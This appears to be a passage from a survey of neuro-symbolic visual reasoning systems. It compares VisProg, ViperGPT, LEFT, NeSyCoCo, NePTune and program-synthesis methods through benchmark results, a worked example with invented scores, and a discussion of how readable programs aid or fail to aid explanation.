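*Visual Programming* uses GPT-3 as the parser in its system, VisProg. The prompt contains example questions with hand-written programs, followed by a new question. GPT-3 writes a program for the new question in the same style, without receiving the picture. For GQA's questions about photographs, the researchers wrote 31 examples. Each line of the program calls one of 20 modules and stores the result under a name that later lines can use. Some modules are trained networks, such as one that locates objects and one that answers simple questions about part of an image. Others are plain code for counting boxes or cropping a picture.

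VisProg scored slightly higher than a single network on a sample of GQA questions. It scored 50.5% with voting across five runs, while ViLT, the question-answering model that VisProg calls for simple questions, scored 47.8% when given the whole question. On NLVR2, which tests statements about pairs of pictures, VisProg scored 62.4% without training on any such pairs, compared with 76.3% for a version of ViLT trained for the task.

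*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses Codex, a language model trained on code, to write Python functions with loops, conditions and arithmetic. The prompt describes what each vision function takes and returns, but not how it works. For the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", the program finds eight muffins and two children, then divides eight by two.

On GQA, ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, the model it calls for simple questions. The gain was larger on RefCOCO, which tests finding an object from a description. ViperGPT scored 72.0% there, while GLIP, the detector it uses, scored 55.0% alone. Networks trained on the datasets still scored much higher, with 72.1% on GQA and 94.0% on RefCOCO.

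### Logic with learned concepts

Ready-made models are less useful in domains that have few of them, such as human movement or robot actions. For this reason, Hsu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *What's Left?*, built LEFT, which can learn its concepts from data. GPT-3.5 translates the question into first-order logic, a formal language with variables and operations such as "exists", "and" and "count". Another operation, iota, picks out the one object that fits a description, as "the" does in "the sphere".

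LEFT has a fixed set of operations but an open list of concepts. When GPT-3.5 uses a new concept word, such as "sphere" or "left", LEFT creates a small network for it, which training on final answers can then adjust. LEFT therefore doesn't need the hand-written list of concept words that the concept learner needed. The risk of reasoning shortcuts remains, because nothing checks that a concept's network matches its name.

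LEFT uses the same logical language for images, 3D scenes, recorded human movement and a simulated robot arm. It scored within a point of the specialised systems on each (for example, 62.0% against 62.7% for NS3D on 3D scenes). When trained on a tenth of CLEVR's training data, it scored 94.1%, below the concept learner's 98.9% but far above MAC's 67.3%. Hsu and colleagues point out that the concept learner has extra knowledge built in, such as that every concept belongs to one of four attributes. LEFT has no such knowledge, so most of the concept learner's lead over MAC probably doesn't depend on that knowledge.

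Hsu and colleagues then tested whether LEFT could use its CLEVR concepts in three new tasks, with 100 examples of each.

| Task | LEFT | VisProg | ViperGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object described | 94% | 35% | 8% |
| Solve a puzzle with several unknown objects | 75% | 27% | 34% |
| Complete a pattern in a grid | 87% | 51% | 4% |

LEFT had a large advantage here because it had trained on CLEVR images and the others had not. The others also had problems besides perception. On the pattern task, only 40% of ViperGPT's programs ran, and a tenth of those gave the right answer.

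LEFT's separate networks also share nothing with each other, so learning "front" does not help with "in front of". Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *NeSyCoCo*, replaced them with one shared network that receives the object's features and a ready-made word vector for the concept. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so in principle the network can score a word that never appeared in training.

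To test this, Kamali and colleagues replaced concept words in CLEVR's programs with similar ones. When they replaced every word on their list, NeSyCoCo scored 73.4% and LEFT 49.5%. The benefit varied greatly from word to word. NeSyCoCo's scores for "huge" correlated at 0.97 with its scores for "large", but its scores for "ball" and "sphere", which most people would call synonyms, were almost uncorrelated (−0.02).

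The prompt also includes a dependency parse of the sentence, the kind of tree the first module network used to build its layouts. On ReaSCAN, a set of instructions about shapes on a grid, NeSyCoCo found the right object in 97.5% of new combinations, compared with 92.3% for LEFT and 85.2% for the best network without programs. The widest gap was for instructions that join clauses with "that is" instead of "and", where NeSyCoCo scored 95.9% and the network without programs 21.7%.

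The comparison is uneven, which makes this weaker evidence of systematic generalization than it seems. The network without programs learned English only from ReaSCAN. NeSyCoCo's parser is a language model whose training data already included many sentences with "that is", so the benchmark's new kind of sentence was not new to it.

A better parser doesn't fix the visual concepts either. On CoGenT, NeSyCoCo, LEFT and a network without programs all scored over 99% on the familiar colours. With the colours swapped, NeSyCoCo scored 78.8% and the other two scored 76.2%.

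### One question through both designs

Suppose a picture shows a yellow cylinder on the left, a red cube in the middle and a green sphere on the right. The question is "Is there a cube left of the sphere?", and the correct answer is yes. The cylinder scores 0.55 for "sphere" because its round end faces the camera. The sphere is partly in shadow and scores 0.50, and the cube scores 0.02. All numbers in this example are invented.

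A program in the style of VisProg, in simplified notation, is

```
spheres = Loc(image, "sphere")
left_part = CropLeft(image, spheres)
cubes = Loc(left_part, "cube")
answer = "yes" if Count(cubes) > 0 else "no"
```

Suppose the first line keeps only the best match, which is the cylinder. The second line crops the picture to the area to the left of the cylinder, which is empty. The third line finds no cubes there, so the answer is "no". The later lines worked correctly, but they couldn't use the real sphere's score of 0.50 because the first line had discarded it.

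The logical version is

exists(x, cube(x) and left(x, iota(y, sphere(y)))).

NeSyCoCo keeps a score for every object. Its iota operation stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

For the real sphere, this gives (0.50 − 0.02) / (0.55 − 0.02) ≈ 0.91. To check whether the cube is left of "the sphere", NeSyCoCo multiplies each candidate's value by the score for the cube being left of that candidate, then takes the highest result. The multiplication represents "and", and taking the highest result represents "exists". The cube scores 0.03 for being left of the cylinder, which gives 1.00 × 0.03 = 0.03. It scores 0.97 for being left of the sphere, which gives 0.91 × 0.97 ≈ 0.88, so the final score is 0.88.

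| | Cylinder | Cube | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "sphere" | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| After iota | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Left of "the sphere" | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Score for "cube" | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The highest score in the last row is 0.85, so the answer is "yes". The cylinder was mistakenly ranked as the best candidate for "the sphere", but it has no cube to its left. The second-best candidate does, which outweighed the early mistake.

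LEFT would not recover so easily. By Kamali and colleagues' account, its iota operation is a softmax, so the candidates' weights sum to 1 and the cylinder reduces the sphere's weight. LEFT also works with log-odds, and it sums the candidates' contributions instead of taking the highest. With the same scores, the cube's probability of being left of "the sphere" is 0.41, so LEFT narrowly answers "no". It would do better with "What colour is the cube left of the sphere?", because that question compares the objects with one another. The cube would still get about 90% of the weight, whereas the VisProg-style code would have no cube to examine.

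Keeping several candidate objects can also cause errors. Suppose the sphere is on the far left with a score of 0.90, the cube is in the middle, and the misleading cylinder is on the right, still with a score of 0.55. No cube is left of the sphere, and the step-by-step program correctly answers "no". In NeSyCoCo, the cylinder keeps a value of about 0.60 after iota and has a cube to its left, so the final score is 0.60 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.57 and NeSyCoCo wrongly answers "yes".

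Still, switching from LEFT's rules to the new ones raised accuracy on ReaSCAN from 92.5% to 96.5%, while the word vectors added only one more point. Kamali and colleagues give another reason for the gain. LEFT's scores have no fixed range, so the scores for "red" may be generally lower than those for "rubber", and one concept then dominates when LEFT takes the smaller of the two.

### NePTune: code with graded scores

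*NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) combined the two designs. A language model writes Python with loops and conditions, as in ViperGPT, but the program can also apply logic to graded scores. The scores come from a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, so the concepts need no training.

First, the language model lists the kinds of object in the question, and a ready-made detector draws boxes around candidates. To find out which of them are blue, the system draws a red box around each candidate in turn and asks the vision-language model "Is the object in the red bounding box blue?" The model gives every possible next word a number, and the system turns the numbers for "Yes" and "No" into a score:

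s = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no).

If "Yes" has a logit of 2 and "No" has a logit of 0, the score is e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. For a relation, the system marks a second object in green and asks about every pair, so ten objects require up to 100 questions.

The logic includes words such as "every". For the question "Is there a brown object behind every red sphere?", each object has a score a for being a red sphere and a score b for having a brown object behind it. The object satisfies the rule to the degree max(1 − a, b), and the final score is the lowest of these values over all the objects. An object that is clearly not a red sphere, with a = 0.05, gets at least 0.95, so it can't lower the final score below that. One clear red sphere with nothing brown behind it makes the answer "no".

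NePTune can still commit to an answer too early. A program can query the vision-language model for an answer in words, such as the shape of an object, and that answer can determine the program's next step. If the answer is wrong, the error affects later steps, as it does in ViperGPT.

Kamali and Kordjamshidi measured how much each part of NePTune contributed to its accuracy on questions that people wrote about CLEVR images. With logical expressions and trained concepts, accuracy was 56.1%. Adding scores from a vision-language model raised it to 68.5%, and adding Python raised it to 87.7%. Part of the last gain probably comes from more programs running without errors. In a separate count with GPT-4o as the parser, 97% of NePTune's programs ran without an error, compared with 70% for NeSyCoCo and 64% for LEFT, because GPT-4o often got their special notation wrong. If programs in the version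 without Python failed about as often as NeSyCoCo's, its 68.5% accuracy was close to the most it could score.

The graded operations also allow training. On Ref-GTA, a test of finding objects in video game scenes, training on 1,000 examples raised the score of NePTune with a small vision-language model from 34.9% to 69.9%. Training the same model directly, without programs, raised its score from 1.6% to 32.6%. Wan and colleagues had made VisProg trainable by keeping probabilities. They relied on a curriculum like the concept learner's, starting with programs that call a vision model once and working up to programs that call one four times.

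### Inferring a program from example images

Unlike these systems, which all start from a sentence, the system in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) starts from pictures. Some of the pictures follow a hidden rule and others break it, and the system has to find the rule. For example, every picture that follows the rule might contain both candles and a birthday cake. A vision-language model proposed the rule "contains candle or candles", which was wrong because one of the pictures that broke the hidden rule also had candles.

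Wüst and colleagues use the vision-language model only to supply the vocabulary and describe the pictures. A search then finds the program:

1. The model looks at the examples and proposes objects, properties and actions that may matter, such as "cake", "colourful" and "blow".
2. It describes each picture with these words, for instance as a birthday cake and colourful candles.
3. A search combines the words with operations such as "exists", "and", "not" and "count" into programs that return true or false.
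4. The system keeps the program that classifies the most examples correctly and breaks ties by how probable the program is.

A program's probability depends partly on its words. The weight of a word is proportional to

(n⁺ / N⁺) · n⁺ / (n⁺ + n⁻),

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative pictures in which it occurs, and N⁺ is the number of positive pictures. With six of each, a word found in all the positive pictures and two negative ones gets 1 × 6/8 = 0.75. A word found in three of each gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

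The search builds only valid programs, so they all run, unlike some of ViperGPT's. It also improves with more examples. With 20 pictures for the concept "carrying a surfboard", one version produced a program that only checked whether someone was holding something, which fitted 96% of the examples. With 100 pictures, it produced a program that required holding, walking and a surfboard. When the vision-language models were given the extra pictures directly, their accuracy stayed flat or fell.

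The programs can't yet express spatial relations, and fitting the examples exactly can be a disadvantage when labels are wrong. Wüst and colleagues found many labelling errors in Bongard-OpenWorld, a dataset of photographs on which two of their five models did better without programs. The looser rules these models proposed in words were less sensitive to a mislabelled example.

### Comparisons with the models alone

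The most informative test of a program is whether it outperforms the vision-language model it calls. Kamali and Kordjamshidi report this comparison for several models, two of which are shown in the table.

| Test | InternVL2.5 alone | In NePTune | Qwen2-VL alone | In NePTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR questions | 90.3% | 92.7% | 93.6% | 82.6% |
| Find the object described, CLEVR | 27.0% | 91.0% | 21.0% | 71.0% |
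| Puzzles | 52.0% | 60.0% | 43.0% | 53.0% |
| Patterns in a grid | 47.0% | 80.0% | 53.0% | 71.0% |
| Find an object, photographs | 76.1% | 78.1% | 81.1% | 80.9% |
| Find an object, video game | 7.0% | 69.7% | 1.8% | 68.9% |

NePTune's biggest gains over vision-language models alone are in finding objects in artificial scenes. The models alone have to produce the coordinates of a box, while NePTune chooses among boxes from a detector. InternVL2.5 recognised single concepts in CLEVR images well, so it may sometimes have identified the right object but given the wrong coordinates. The detector alone scored only 27.9% on the video game, so it cannot account for the whole gain. A fairer comparison would let the vision-language model choose among the same boxes.

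NePTune's effect on ordinary questions depends on the kind of reasoning. It raised InternVL2.5's score from 74.6% to 87.1% on counting, where the program adds up the scores, but lowered it from 98.6% to 91.9% on comparisons such as "Are these the same colour?". Breaking up a question helps only if the model can answer the parts, and these models were poor at judging whether two boxed objects matched. Qwen2-VL had more trouble with such judgements, which may explain why it lost 11 points on CLEVR. On photographs, NePTune with InternVL2.5 scored 78.1% with an extra verification step. Without that step, it scored 71.6%, which was lower than InternVL2.5 alone.

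Wüst and colleagues tested newer models. Their programs raised each of five open models' average score across five datasets by 5.5 to 13.5 points. The largest gains were on CLEVR-Hans3, whose rules combine several properties of artificial objects. All five models had scored 46% to 50% on it, no better than guessing, and they reached 66% to 86% with programs. On COCOLogic, a dataset of photographs with logical rules, three models improved and two got worse.

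They also compared their method with GPT-5 in a mode that writes out long reasoning before answering. A model's running cost depends largely on how many tokens, or pieces of text, it reads and writes.

| System | COCOLogic | Tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 78.5% | 115,813 | 65.0% | 98,046 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning, with programs | 81.8% | 17,404 | 68.3% | 8,058 |
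| GPT-5, low reasoning, with programs | 84.3% | 183,387 | 70.0% | 84,642 |

The leads in accuracy are weak evidence, because each figure comes from one run and the datasets have only ten rules and three rules. The saving in tokens is much clearer. Without reasoning, the version with programs used about a seventh as many tokens on one dataset and a twelfth as many on the other. For Qwen3, another model in the comparison, long reasoning was more accurate than programs on COCOLogic (81.8% against 78.8%).

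The newest models in these comparisons are from 2025, and those tested with NePTune are from 2024. Programs help most where the model's own reasoning is poor, so the gains may shrink as models improve. The evidence for a lasting advantage is strongest for counting and for combining many examples, where exact procedures replace something the models do unreliably.

### Hints for abstract puzzles

Such a lead can disappear quickly, as it did on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. Every cell has to be right, and the solver gets two attempts.

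*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around Grok-4, a large language model. The system divides each grid into objects, mostly with ordinary code that finds connected foreground cells and records each object's position, colours and holes. The language model then suggests changes from a fixed list of 22 patterns, and the system keeps the suggestions that recur across the example pairs. If a suggestion amounts to a complete program, the system runs it and checks whether it produces the right grids. Otherwise, it turns the best suggestions into a hint that the language model uses to produce the answer. In the full version, the model produces several answers this way, and the system chooses each cell's colour by a vote among them.

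| System | Score on the public tasks |
|---|---|
| Grok-4, as listed | 16.0% |
| Language model with one answer, no hints | 15.0% |
| With voting only | 17.5% |
| With hints only | 20.5% |
| With hints and voting | 24.4% |
| ARC Lang Solver alone | 26.6% |
| Both solvers combined | 30.8% |

Hints added 5.5 points without voting and 6.9 with it, so the improvement did not come only from more attempts. But hints also require extra processing and a longer prompt, and Das and colleagues don't claim to have completely isolated the hints' effect. ARC Lang Solver, which writes and revises instructions in plain language, did slightly better without any list of patterns. The combination chooses two of the four answers the solvers propose, and its higher score means the solvers succeed on partly different puzzles.

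In July 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, listed a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, which is three times the combined score. The two scores may come from different puzzles, because Das and colleagues used the public set and ARC Prize usually tests models on puzzles it withholds. But a difference in test sets is very unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points, so progress in general models raised scores far more here than hand-designed structure did. The comparison doesn't show whether hints would help the newer model, but they could add at most 7.5 points.

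### What a readable program reveals

A readable program is most useful for finding which part failed. The VisProg paper examines about 100 runs for each task. On GQA, wrong programs were the leading cause of error and affected 16% of the sample, so better example programs might help. On NLVR2, the main problem was the question-answering model. People could also use the intermediate results to reword their instructions, for example by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". Rewording raised VisProg's score for naming objects in pictures from 63.7 to 75.7.

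Wüst and colleagues could correct the rules themselves. Some of Qwen3's programs for CLEVR-Hans3 referred to red or gold, colours that were common in the positive examples but not part of the rule. Removing both words from the vocabulary raised the score by 13.3 points. A person could not remove a word in this way from a model that works alone. The correction still required someone to recognise that the colours were irrelevant.

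Surís and colleagues claim that ViperGPT guarantees "faithfulness by construction". Python does compute the answer from values a person can see, but this doesn't establish module-wise faithfulness, because a function called `find` may return the wrong thing. Surís and colleagues consider it impractical to check each module's output, since nobody has labelled the correct outputs. Instead, they replace a module with one that returns an uninformative output, such as the whole image, and measure how much accuracy falls. This shows how much the system relies on the module but not how often the module is right.

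A program also explains less when each call does more of the work. To find a drink without alcohol, ViperGPT's program uses one model to identify each drink and another to determine whether that drink contains alcohol. A person can check both answers, but not how either model reached them. A one-line program that passed the whole question to a single model would be easy to read but would explain nothing about how the answer was reached. Names in a program can also mislead. In NeSyCoCo, ball(x) looks as sensible as sphere(x), and a reader can tell only from the scores that the system doesn't connect the two.

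The language model adds another opaque step, because the program doesn't show why the model chose it. LEFT can detect a program with invalid notation and request another, but it can't recover from a valid program that answers a different question. In NePTune, nearly all programs run, and these mismatches between program and question are now the main source of error. People can catch them by comparing the program with the question.

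In some systems, the answer may not follow from the readable part. Das and colleagues' language model often writes the final grid itself, and a person who reads the hint can't tell whether the model followed it. *COCO-Tree* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2025) combines a vision-language model's score for a caption with the score of a readable chain of related concepts. On two of its datasets, the model's score is weighted 0.8 and the chain's 0.2. If the model gives a wrong caption 0.9 and the right one 0.6, while their chains score 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are 0.76 and 0.66. The system then picks the wrong caption, although the chain it displays for the right one has the higher score.
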